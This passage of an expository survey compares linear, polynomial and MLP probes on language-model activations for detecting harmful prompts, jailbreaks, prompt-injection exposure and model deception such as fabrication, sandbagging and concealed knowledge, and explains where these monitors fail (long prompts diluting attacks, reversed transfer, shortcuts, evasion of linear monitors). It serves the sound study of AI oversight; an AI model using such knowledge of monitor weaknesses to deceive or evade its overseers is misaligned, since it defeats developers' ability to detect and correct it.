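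*Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the training statements were all affirmative, so the probe had no examples to show it how negation differs from falsehood. Later researchers found that linear classifiers could also tell true statements from false ones using the activations, and linear probes became the usual baseline, but the older design is still used. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) applied a probe with the same hidden layers to exam questions on Llama-3.1-8B and got an AUROC of 0.84 for anatomy but only 0.61 for abstract algebra.

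### Truncated polynomial classifiers

A polynomial probe includes products of coordinates explicitly, whereas an MLP probe has to learn which combinations of features matter. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add products of two coordinates, then three, up to five. They call the result a truncated polynomial classifier because evaluation can stop after any order.

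The second-order version computes

score = b + w·h + Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼhᵢhⱼ

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight on the product of coordinates i and j. For Gemma 3 27B, with its 5,376 coordinates, this needs about 29 million second-order weights. A full third-order term would need 155 billion.

Oldfield and colleagues avoid this by restricting each order to a small number of directions. The term of order k becomes

λ₁(u₁·h)ᵏ + λ₂(u₂·h)ᵏ + ⋯ + λ_R(u_R·h)ᵏ

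so the probe measures the activation along R directions, raises each result to the power k and adds them up with weights λ. With R = 64, each order adds 344,128 parameters, and the whole fifth-order classifier has 1,381,889.

One direction is enough for the example of belief and assertion. When both features are ±1, (a + b)² = 2 + 2ab, so the square of their sum depends only on their product. On real activations, probes with one direction per order often failed to improve reliably on a linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues suggest using at least about 32 directions per order.

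They train the classifier one order at a time:

1. Fit an ordinary linear probe and freeze its weights.
2. Add the second-order term and train only the new weights, so that the combined score has the lowest possible loss.
3. Freeze those weights too, and repeat for the third, fourth and fifth orders.

Each stage is a working classifier. When the researchers trained all the orders together, stopping early gave unreliable results.

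A monitor can use the stages to spend more computation on difficult prompts. For example, it could stop if the linear probe gives a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, and otherwise add the second-order term and check again. With a suitable threshold, this method often matched the full classifier's performance while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe. The absolute saving is small, since even the full classifier has only about 0.005% as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B.

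#### Results on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues tested the classifier on WildGuardMix, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to evade safeguards. The probes read the average activation over the prompt. The MLP probe was matched in size to the polynomial, and a bilinear probe used only products of two coordinates. These are the F1 scores on about 1,700 test prompts, averaged over five training runs:

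| Probe | Parameters (Gemma) | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,377 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Bilinear | 344,129 | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| MLP | 1,382,147 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Fifth-order polynomial | 1,381,889 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beats the MLP probe on all four models, but by an average of only 0.3 points, or roughly six prompts. It beats the linear probe by an average of 0.9 points. Every probe scored at least 95 on held-out prompts from the training set, but scores dropped by about 11 points on the test set, far more than any difference between probes.

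Choosing a better layer for the linear probe would have closed most of its gap with the polynomial probe on Llama 3.2 3B. The main comparison considered only layers 16 and 20, where the polynomial led by 1.2 points. A wider sweep included layer 12, where both probes had their best validation scores. On the test set, the polynomial scored 84.8 at that layer and the linear probe scored 84.6, slightly higher than the polynomial at layer 16.

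The polynomial had a larger advantage on some other datasets. Oldfield and colleagues ran the probes for layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, without retraining, on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. The F1 score was 46.3 for the linear probe, 53.0 for a deeper MLP probe and 57.7 for the polynomial. The polynomial caught more toxic prompts than the linear probe (82% against 79%) while flagging fewer harmless ones (8.0% against 12.5%), so a different threshold can't explain its lead. On a set of texts from OpenAI's moderation research, its lead over the linear probe was 2.8 points. These results come from one layer of one model, and the datasets differ in what they count as harmful.

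### Nonlinear probes on unfamiliar lies

Moustafa and colleagues ran a harder test, because they tested their probes on different kinds of lies from those in the training data. Their main experiment, described earlier, used Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two depths. They trained on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, whereas Oldfield and colleagues had about 70,000 training prompts.

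The same four test sets come from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that models produced themselves. The model that denies knowing the user's gender was fine-tuned to keep it secret. The two sets about hazardous knowledge put the model in a harmful context, such as helping to make a bioweapon.

The researchers compared logistic regression, a class-mean probe, the two-dimensional truth probe from *Truth is Universal* and a repeated-deletion probe based on iterative null-space projection. They also tested three other detectors:

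- The quadratic probe is a truncated polynomial classifier that stops at the second order.
- The follow-up probe asks "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the reply, and applies logistic regression to the last token.
- The upper-bound probe applies logistic regression to the same follow-up tokens, but is trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

The AUROCs at 20% and 66% depth were:

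| Test set and depth | Logistic regression | Quadratic | Two-dimensional truth | Class-mean | Repeated deletion | Follow-up | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about itself, 20% | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Lies about itself, 66% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| User's gender, 20% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| User's gender, 66% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
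| Hazardous multiple choice, 20% | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Hazardous multiple choice, 66% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Hazardous know-how, 20% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Hazardous know-how, 66% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The quadratic probe does worse than logistic regression on average, and the two-dimensional probe's lead of 0.01 is mostly due to rounding. These averages are hard to interpret because they combine good rankings with reversed ones. Reversing the scores wherever the AUROC is below 0.5 gives an average of 0.73 for logistic regression and 0.67 for the quadratic probe, so reversed rankings don't fully explain the quadratic probe's deficit. Someone using a real monitor could not make this correction, because they would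 not know which scores to reverse.

The test may have put the quadratic probe at a disadvantage. Moustafa and colleagues describe training on the activations of individual tokens and testing on the average activation over the answer. Averaging the activations doesn't change a fixed linear probe's average score, but it can remove the products of features that a quadratic probe uses. If features a and b are both +1 at one token and both −1 at the next, their product is +1 at each token, but each feature averages to zero, so the product of the averages is zero.

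#### Why some scores are far below 0.5

Moustafa and colleagues call the reversed ranking on hazardous know-how "anti-transfer" and note that the original Liars' Bench study also found it, with an AUROC of 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is the reverse of its representation of a false denial of knowledge.

The example of belief and assertion suggests how this could happen. The Mistral probes appear to have learned from fabrications, in which the model asserts something it does not believe (a = −1, b = +1). The score b − a separates fabrications, which score 2, from honest answers, which score 0. But when a model denies knowledge it has (a = +1, b = −1), the score is −2, so the lie ranks below every honest answer.

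The product ab would classify both kinds of lie correctly. A quadratic probe can represent ab, but if fabrications are the only lies in its training data, b − a works equally well on that data, so training doesn't favor ab. This may be why the quadratic probe's scores on this set were reversed too.

Moustafa and colleagues also trained logistic probes on each type of lie separately. Training only on omissions gave the best results on hazardous know-how at both depths, and training on the full mixture of lies was not best for any test set. Both results fit this explanation, because a linear probe trained on lies that point in opposite directions has to trade accuracy on some for accuracy on others. They could equally mean that the probes had learned something else, such as how detailed an answer is.

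A quadratic probe should gain most from mixed training data, and an experiment on Gemma-2-27B, with all probes trained on the full mixture, gives some support for this. On ordinary activations, the average AUROC was 0.503 for logistic regression and 0.555 for the quadratic probe. Nearly all of the gain came from hazardous know-how, where logistic regression tended to rank the answers in reverse (AUROC 0.35) and the quadratic probe was barely better than guessing (0.54).

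The Gemma experiment also tested probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a small number of features, in this case chosen from 131,072. These probes did about as well as probes on the ordinary activations, and the quadratic probe had a similar lead, at 0.52 against 0.48.

#### What the upper-bound probe can tell

The upper-bound probe is linear, yet it averages 0.93 on Mistral. This suggests that the main obstacle is transfer from the training lies to the test lies, not a signal that only a nonlinear probe can read. But the upper-bound probe reads the tokens after the follow-up question, while most of the other probes read the answer. The question may cause the model to compare its answer with what it represents as true and encode the result along a single direction. A linear probe could then read the signal after the question even if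 only a nonlinear probe can read it in the answer.

The follow-up probe is a fairer comparison because it uses the same tokens and the same type of classifier. Its average AUROC was 0.41, so the training data accounts for the whole gap to 0.93 at that position. Some of the gap may come from the upper-bound probe learning quirks of each test set, because it trains on examples from the same set.

On Gemma, the upper-bound probe reached only 0.61 on the hazardous multiple-choice questions, even though it was trained on examples from that set. The signal there might be nonlinear, weak or absent. An MLP probe trained on the same tokens and examples would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Moustafa and colleagues did not include one.

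### When an MLP probe wins

A direct comparison keeps the training data, layer and tokens the same and changes only the classifier. Kumar's MLP probe could hardly show a gain because the linear probe was already close to perfect. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), where there was more room for improvement, trained probes on medical questions and answers in a textbook style and tested them on 16 combinations of language model and writing style. An MLP probe raised the AUROC by an average of 0.037 over the linear probe.

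The paper concludes that the truth signal is mostly linear because the confidence intervals of the two probes overlapped in 15 of the 16 cases. This overlap is weak evidence against a gain, since small improvements in many cases can add up to a reliable one. But on the clinical style, the hardest, a simple probe based on the difference between class means beat logistic regression by 0.070, probably because it fitted the textbook style less closely.

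An MLP probe can also do worse than a linear one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested whether probes could detect that an AI agent had read malicious instructions hidden in other material. Linear probes at four layers averaged an AUROC of 0.964 (range 0.948 to 0.972), while the MLP probes ranged from 0.892 to 0.947. All the probes used the same learning rate and trained for ten passes through the data, so the MLP probes might have done better with settings chosen for them.

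#### Gemini's misuse probes

The largest apparent gain from nonlinear probes comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). The paper trains probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its attention probes pass each token's activation through a small MLP and then learn how much weight to give each token. All the test sets differed from the training data, and some contained prompts close to a million tokens long. The main measure was an error rate weighted to penalise false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

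The linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, had an error rate of 6.2%, compared with 2.5% for the best attention probe trained only on short prompts. The gap depends heavily on how the probes combine tokens. On long prompts containing an attack, the linear probe missed 99% of attacks, and a standard attention probe with an MLP still missed 88%. A version that averages over windows of ten tokens during training and takes the highest-scoring tokens at test time missed only 1.7%.

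Changing how a linear probe combines tokens had a similar effect on jailbreaks. A probe that averages across tokens missed 70% of them, while one that takes the maximum of a moving average missed 3%. However, the second probe also falsely flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the first. A linear probe can therefore detect the jailbreaks, although the attention probes did so with far fewer false alarms. None of these results isolates the MLP's contribution.

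Kramár and colleagues also tested their designs on standard text-classification tasks using Gemma 2 9B. The median AUROC was 0.98 for the best attention probe and 0.95 for logistic regression. The largest gain was on everyday moral judgements, where the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. They suggest that the MLP may explain part of this gain, but the attention probe also combines tokens differently.

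The logistic regression figures came from earlier work. When Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe with their own system, its median AUROC was only 0.81. They attribute the low score to training settings tuned for probes with at least 10 to 100 times as many parameters. The gap between the two linear baselines is about four times the gap between logistic regression and the best attention probe. If the linear probe in the Gemini experiment had the same problem, some of its 6.2% error rate is due to poor training.

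#### Comparisons without a fitted linear probe

Some studies infer that information is encoded nonlinearly when an MLP probe reads it more accurately than the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to an intermediate layer to see which token they favour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found ten cases in which the logit lens could not read information that still influenced the model's output. An MLP probe recovered the information in five of them. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the difference in accuracy between an MLP and the logit lens as a measure of nonlinear encoding.

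Neither comparison shows that a nonlinear probe is necessary. The logit lens uses fixed weights that the model learned for predicting its next token. A linear probe can fit new weights to the property being probed, so it might recover the same information along a direction that the output weights don't use.

Fitted linear probes can be less accurate than nonlinear ones without misleading researchers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) found that nonlinear probes were somewhat more accurate at reading directions and angles from activations. Both kinds of probe gave the same ranking of models and the same pattern across layers, so the researchers used linear probes for their main experiments. The extra accuracy matters more for a safety monitor, which has to judge individual answers.

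The case for a nonlinear probe is clearest when someone has already removed the linear signal, as Ravfogel and colleagues did with gender in word vectors. Training a language model to evade a linear monitor could have a similar effect if the information remained but a linear probe could no longer detect it.

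## Overfitting: sample size, selection and changed conditions

Reading more layers or adding nonlinear terms gives a probe more weights to fit but no extra labelled examples. A probe with too many weights for its data overfits, meaning it fits accidents of the training examples and does worse on new ones. Researchers can also overfit by trying many probes and reporting whichever scores best. A probe that does well on new examples from the same dataset can still fail when conditions change.

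### How many labels a linear probe can memorise

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a linear boundary can divide a set of points. In D dimensions, a boundary with a constant term can produce

C(N, D) = 2 · [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + ⋯ + (N−1 choose D) ]

different labellings of N points. The points must be in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on a line. There are 2ᴺ possible labellings, and C(N, D) equals 2ᴺ whenever N is at most D + 1. Up to that number of examples, a linear probe can fit any labels perfectly, including random ones.

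In two dimensions, a line can produce all eight labellings of three points but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the combinations of belief and assertion, a line cannot produce the labelling that separates lies from honest answers, or its reverse.

A linear probe on one layer of width 4,096 can fit random labels on up to 4,097 examples. Joining six such layers gives 24,576 dimensions and raises the limit to 24,577 examples. Beyond the limit, the share of possible labellings that the probe can fit falls to exactly half at twice the limit (49,154 examples) and to almost zero soon after.

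Some deception datasets are far smaller than even the single-layer limit. Yoo and Skapars trained on 59 honest and 172 deceptive role-play answers, using activations with 4,096 coordinates. A linear probe could fit any labels on those 231 answers, so a perfect training score would not be evidence of a signal. The FIBS study had about 153,000 training transcripts, too many for a linear probe on six layers to memorise random labels.

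A probe that could fit random labels may still work well on real ones. How much the extra inputs hurt depends on the strength of the signal and the number of examples. Suppose lies and honest answers differ by d′ = 2 along one direction, and every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe uses the difference between the class means as its weights, and estimates it from n examples of each class, the separation on new answers is about

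d′ₙₑᵥ = d′² / √(d′² + 2D/n)

The term 2D/n is the sampling error summed over all D coordinates. The resulting AUROCs are:

| Examples per class | One layer | Six layers, only one with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5,000 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 50,000 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

If all six layers carried independent evidence of the same strength, the joined probe would reach 0.94 with 500 examples per class, compared with 0.73 for one layer. Joining layers can therefore help even with few labels, but only if the layers add new evidence. The stacking results suggest that they mostly hold near-copies of the same evidence. The table probably overstates the damage from overfitting, because real activations vary mainly along a limited number of directions.

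### What the countermeasures do

**An L2 penalty** adds λ‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. Without a penalty, logistic regression has no best solution on examples that it can separate perfectly, because doubling the separating weights always lowers the loss. The penalty also discourages the probe from relying on directions in which activations barely vary, since those need large weights to affect the score. For example, in ridge regression, which uses squared error, the penalty multiplies the weight on a principal component with variance s² by s²/(s² + λ). With λ = 1, a component with variance 9 keeps 90% of its weight, and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10%.

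**Dimension reduction** removes some directions completely. Yoo and Skapars kept the first 100 principal components, which lowers the memorisation limit from 4,097 examples to 101. By Cover's formula, a linear probe on those components could fit only about 3% of random labellings of 231 examples, and with 14 components practically none. Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so it can't overfit them, but it may discard a weak signal that the probe needs.

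**Early stopping** ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops falling. Gradient descent that starts from small weights fits high-variance directions first, so stopping early has much the same effect as an L2 penalty. The held-out examples can't be used for training, which is a drawback when only a few hundred are labelled.

Early stopping isn't always necessary. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples for 1,000 steps and saw at most mild overfitting on validation data, even though one layer of the MLP inside their attention probes has 10,000 weights. They used weight decay, which also keeps weights small. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to overfitting unless you know how the researchers trained the probe.

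**Held-out scores for stacking**, obtained by the cross-fitting described earlier, matter most when the first-stage probes can memorise their training data. With 2,000 examples and layers 4,096 wide, a weakly penalised probe can separate its training examples perfectly even at a layer with no signal. The second stage can learn to ignore such a layer only if it is trained on held-out scores.

### Choosing a probe is also fitting

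Picking the layer, architecture or random seed with the best test score inflates that score, as it did for the specialised deception probes chosen by their test results. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured this effect for layers. They trained linear probes to predict properties such as a word's last letter from the activations of 16 language models. For each task, they split 800 examples into three parts and fitted a probe at each of 12 layers.

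To avoid choosing a layer by its test score, they picked the layer for each of the three parts using accuracy on the other two. Reporting the best layer's test score instead would have raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

The measured gap is about as large as chance could produce. An accuracy of 0.8 measured on 800 examples has a standard error of 0.014. If 12 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the best would exceed the average by about 0.023. Probes at different layers make many of the same errors, which reduces this difference. The measured gap may be slightly too small, because the scores used to choose a layer came from probes partly trained on the test part. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this and did not run the fully separated version.

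The inflation grows with fewer test examples or more candidates. With 100 test examples, the same calculation gives an inflation of 0.065 for 12 layers. If a researcher also tried five architectures and ten seeds at each layer, the best of the 600 probes would exceed the average by about 0.12. These figures are upper limits because real probes share errors, but selection alone could easily produce a gain of a few hundredths on a small test set.

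#### Seeds and automated search

Kramár and colleagues trained each architecture with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. Compared with the median seed, this lowered their weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. Choosing seeds by their test error would have appeared to lower it by 2.1 points.

Choosing seeds on test data could have changed the ranking of the architectures. The standard attention probe had an error of 3.5% with the seed chosen on validation data, but its best seed on the test data had an error of 1.8%. The best new architecture had an error of 2.5% with its seed chosen on validation data, so the standard probe would have ranked ahead of it. For the linear probe that averages over tokens, the median and best seeds differed by only 0.3 points, as expected for a model whose loss has a single minimum. Nonlinear probes therefore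 give researchers more opportunities to select a lucky result.

The gap between the seed chosen on validation data and the seed that did best on the test data is only partly due to luck. The validation data contained no long prompts or jailbreaks, so they gave little information about which seed would handle those well.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. They believe that much of an early improvement came from "climbing randomness", because the search favored designs that happened to get a good random seed. The final designs improved less on test data than on validation data. Scoring each design over several seeds reduced the problem but required more compute.

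### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of probe types. It covers 113 binary classification tasks, mostly on Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,024 training examples each. Five kinds of probe read the last token at one layer: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and MLPs. Validation data determined which of ten settings each probe used. When data was plentiful and balanced, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUROC.

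The researchers then made the task harder in four ways. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%, flipped up to half of the labels, and tested on altered data such as translations. They expected probes on sparse-autoencoder features to do well here. Those probes had far fewer weights to fit because they used only 16 or 128 features, each of which tends to represent a recognisable concept.

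Averaged over the tasks, logistic regression beat the sparse-autoencoder probes in all four conditions. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding the sparse-autoencoder probes to the five standard types and choosing the best on validation data gave no meaningful improvement. For flipped labels and altered test data, the comparison included only logistic regression and one sparse-autoencoder probe. The results show that having fewer weights isn't enough for a probe to do well if its features leave out information required for the task. They don't show whether an MLP would beat logistic regression under the same conditions.

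Validation data are also less useful for choosing a probe when labels are scarce. With very few examples, most methods reached a perfect validation AUROC, so the choice depended on the tie-breaking rule. Adding candidates can be harmful even with more data. Under the standard conditions, including sparse-autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average test score because they sometimes had the best validation score but did worse on the test data.

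A very simple classifier can be less affected by wrong labels. In one dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. A single sparse-autoencoder feature, a 128-feature probe and logistic regression had about the same overall accuracy. On the sentences where the vote differed from the original label, the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst by a considerable margin. Some of the votes may also be wrong, since human judges disagreed with only 13% of the labels in an earlier check.

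### When the test data come from somewhere else

Testing a probe on held-out examples can reveal memorisation, but not a shortcut that also works on those examples. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A probe on the last token could use this difference to score well on every random split of the data.

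Acharya and colleagues found a similar problem in their letter-counting task. Longer words had higher counts, so word length alone predicted the answer with 0.439 accuracy, compared with 0.311 for always guessing the most common answer. Balancing the word lengths left other shortcuts, such as the letter the question asked about. A predictor that used only simple properties of the word still reached an accuracy of about 0.61.

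A 2026 test found that deception probes performed much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. It used five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets from the original Llama 70B study: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. The logistic probes had a mean AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from their training dataset. When each probe was tested on the other two datasets, the mean AUROC over 30 tests was 0.468.

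In all five models, probes trained on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, a consistent reversal that the average obscures. Inverting the scores would have given 0.73 to 0.84. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging dataset reached 0.99 to 1.00 even on the smallest model, which suggests that they may have used some quirk of the dataset's multiple-choice format.

The test has two weaknesses as evidence about a model's own deception. The small models read answers that the 70B model had written, so they were not lying themselves. The probes also used a layer just over a quarter of the way through each network. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored 0.157, while Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 on versions of the same two datasets using a layer near the middle. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, but the experiments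 also used different examples and training settings.

#### Why a penalty doesn't remove shortcuts

A small example shows how a probe can score perfectly in training and then reverse. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for lies and −1 for honest answers, and another, which reflects the format of the answer, is +3 for lies and −3 for honest answers. Either coordinate separates the training data, so the labels give the probe no reason to prefer one. As with joined layers of different scales, an L2 penalty favours the larger coordinate. The best penalised probe gives the format three times as much weight as the deception coordinate, and its score is proportional to

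1 × deception coordinate + 3 × format coordinate

On a new dataset where the link between format and lying is reversed, lies score 1 − 9 = −8 and honest answers score 8, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Training on more examples of the original kind would not help, and neither would using an MLP, because the format would still predict lying in the training data.

Adding training examples in which the format and the label disagree would solve the problem. If the data also include examples in which they agree, and the penalty is weak, the best linear probe puts all its weight on the deception coordinate. Real data are noisier, so the probe would need more than a few examples of disagreement, but it wouldn't need more capacity.

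### Restricting a probe to directions that transfer

Yoo and Skapars tried to remove shortcuts by limiting which principal components a role-play probe could use. The restricted probe described earlier adds components one at a time, choosing whichever most improves AUROC on the new dataset. Because this selection needs labelled examples from that dataset, the result shows how well a probe could perform with a good choice of components, not how well a monitor would perform in practice.

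They also tried a method that needs no labels from the new dataset. They showed a language model the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both of two runs. A probe limited to those 19 beat the unrestricted probe on both of the harder datasets:

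| What the role-play probe can use | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new dataset | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The choice of components mattered more than their number. Keeping the 19 components with the greatest variance worked much worse on both datasets. Only one of the components chosen with sandbagging labels was among the top 18 by variance, so ordinary dimension reduction would have discarded nearly all of them. The components that the original role-play probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations, and several seemed to track explicit wording such as "Yes" and "No".

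The description method looks promising for insider trading, but its gain on sandbagging was small. All the results come from one layer of one model and one training dataset. Only five components were useful for more than one new dataset, which is evidence against there being a single small set of directions that works for every kind of deception.

Kantamneni and colleagues had limited success with a similar idea. They used a language model to rank eight sparse-autoencoder features by relevance and dropped the less relevant ones. This improved AUROC on altered test data by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of three tasks, far less than the alterations had lowered it. A feature with a sensible description can still be too narrow. One that responded to the phrase "living room" separated English examples almost perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

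### Longer inputs

The Gemini probes failed on long prompts for a simpler reason. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens of a million-token prompt. A probe that averages over tokens gives the attack one ten-thousandth of the weight. An attention probe can give it more, but the weights must still add up to 1. To give the attack half the weight, the probe must weight each attack token about 10,000 times as heavily as an ordinary token, which requires an attention score about 9.2 higher, since ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such a large difference.

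Kramár and colleagues tested several ways to fix this:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, maximum only at test time | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Maximum in training and testing | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows, then maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
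| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

Judging a prompt by its highest-scoring token keeps ordinary text from diluting an attack, but any one of the tokens in a million-token prompt can then cause a false alarm. The windowed probe instead computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single odd token, and an attack of a few dozen tokens can still fill a whole window.

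The last row shows that the ordinary attention probe had enough capacity for long prompts and only lacked training examples of them. Adding those examples made training 22 times as expensive, mainly because their activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory. The windowed probe, trained only on short prompts, had nearly the same error.

The new architecture didn't handle every change in conditions well. It still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 36% for the attention probe. On attacks that a language model had disguised as part of a story, it missed 42% and the attention probe missed 43%. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help, but the experiments don't isolate their effect.

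### More data or a larger probe?

Comparing a probe's scores on three sets of data can indicate what to change. If it does well on its training examples but poorly on held-out examples from the same dataset, it is overfitting and needs more examples, a stronger penalty or fewer inputs. If it does poorly on both despite plenty of data and careful training, a larger probe or a different layer may help. If it does well on both but fails on a new dataset, the refitting checks described earlier can show whether narrow training data are the cause.

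Most of the failures described here are of the last kind, and there is no particular reason to expect a larger probe to fix them. Broader data can help even a simple linear probe, as the extra speaking styles did in Kumar's experiment. Changing the architecture is worth trying when researchers know how conditions will differ, as with prompt length, or when they aren't sure which layer is best, as with the benchmarks left out of training in the Geometry-Lite tests.

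Even broad training data may not cover the ways a scheming model would deceive, and probes may also degrade when developers optimise a model against them.

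## When the probe computes the answer itself

A probe that predicts deception may be reading something the language model has already computed, or it may be computing the label itself from other information in the activations. The score can be the same in both cases. A probe with more capacity can compute more itself, so the ambiguity is greatest for probes that read many layers or tokens and combine them nonlinearly.

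### What extra layers add

Let H₁ be the activations of all tokens at the first layer of a frozen model, H₂ those at the next layer, and so on up to the last layer, H_L. Each layer depends only on the one before, so anyone with H₁ and the model's weights could calculate all the rest. For any label Y, it follows that

I(Y; H₁, H₂, …, H_L) = I(Y; H₁) ≤ I(Y; text)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that processing data can't add information about anything else. Joining later layers to the first therefore adds no information, but it can make the existing information easier to extract.

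At a single token, however, later layers can add information about the label. Suppose a model replies "Yes" when asked whether it answered accurately. The input vector for "Yes" is the same whether or not the reply is a lie, so it contains no information about the label. Attention then brings in information from the earlier answer, so a later layer at that token can contain a full bit about the label. Two layers at one token can also contain more information together than either does alone. But all of this information was already in the first layer's activations for the whole text.

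A very large probe that reads every token at the first layer is a text classifier. It might learn to spot false statements while using the model only to turn words into numbers. Its accuracy would show that the text predicts the label, but would be little evidence about what the model represents. None of the deception probes described so far is that extreme, though the axial probe in the FIBS study comes closest because it is a small transformer.

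The argument assumes a single frozen model. If two models with different weights process the same text, their activations differ, and the difference can carry information about the models that isn't in the text.

### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun, from a word's activation. The activations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer.

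The control task replaces the real tags with random ones. Each distinct word gets a tag drawn at random, with roughly the same frequencies as the real tags, and keeps it in every sentence. "Run" might always be an adjective, for example. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test set also appear in training, so memorisation works on new sentences too. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

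| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, 40% dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| MLP, 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

With the default settings, the MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones. Its advantage on the real tags could easily come from being better at memorising words.

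Dropout sets a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. It was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which is already small here because memorised tags also work on the test set. Dropping 40% of 1,000 hidden units still leaves about 600 active, far more than tagging needs.

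Tighter limits worked better. Cutting the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Strong weight decay or fewer training sentences also helped, but only at some settings.

The last two rows of the table also show that a probe's ability to memorise depends on more than its number of weights. ELMo's activations have 1,024 coordinates, so both probes have about 10,700 weights. The only difference is that the MLP applies a ReLU between its two weight matrices, yet it is 16.6 points better at memorising random tags.

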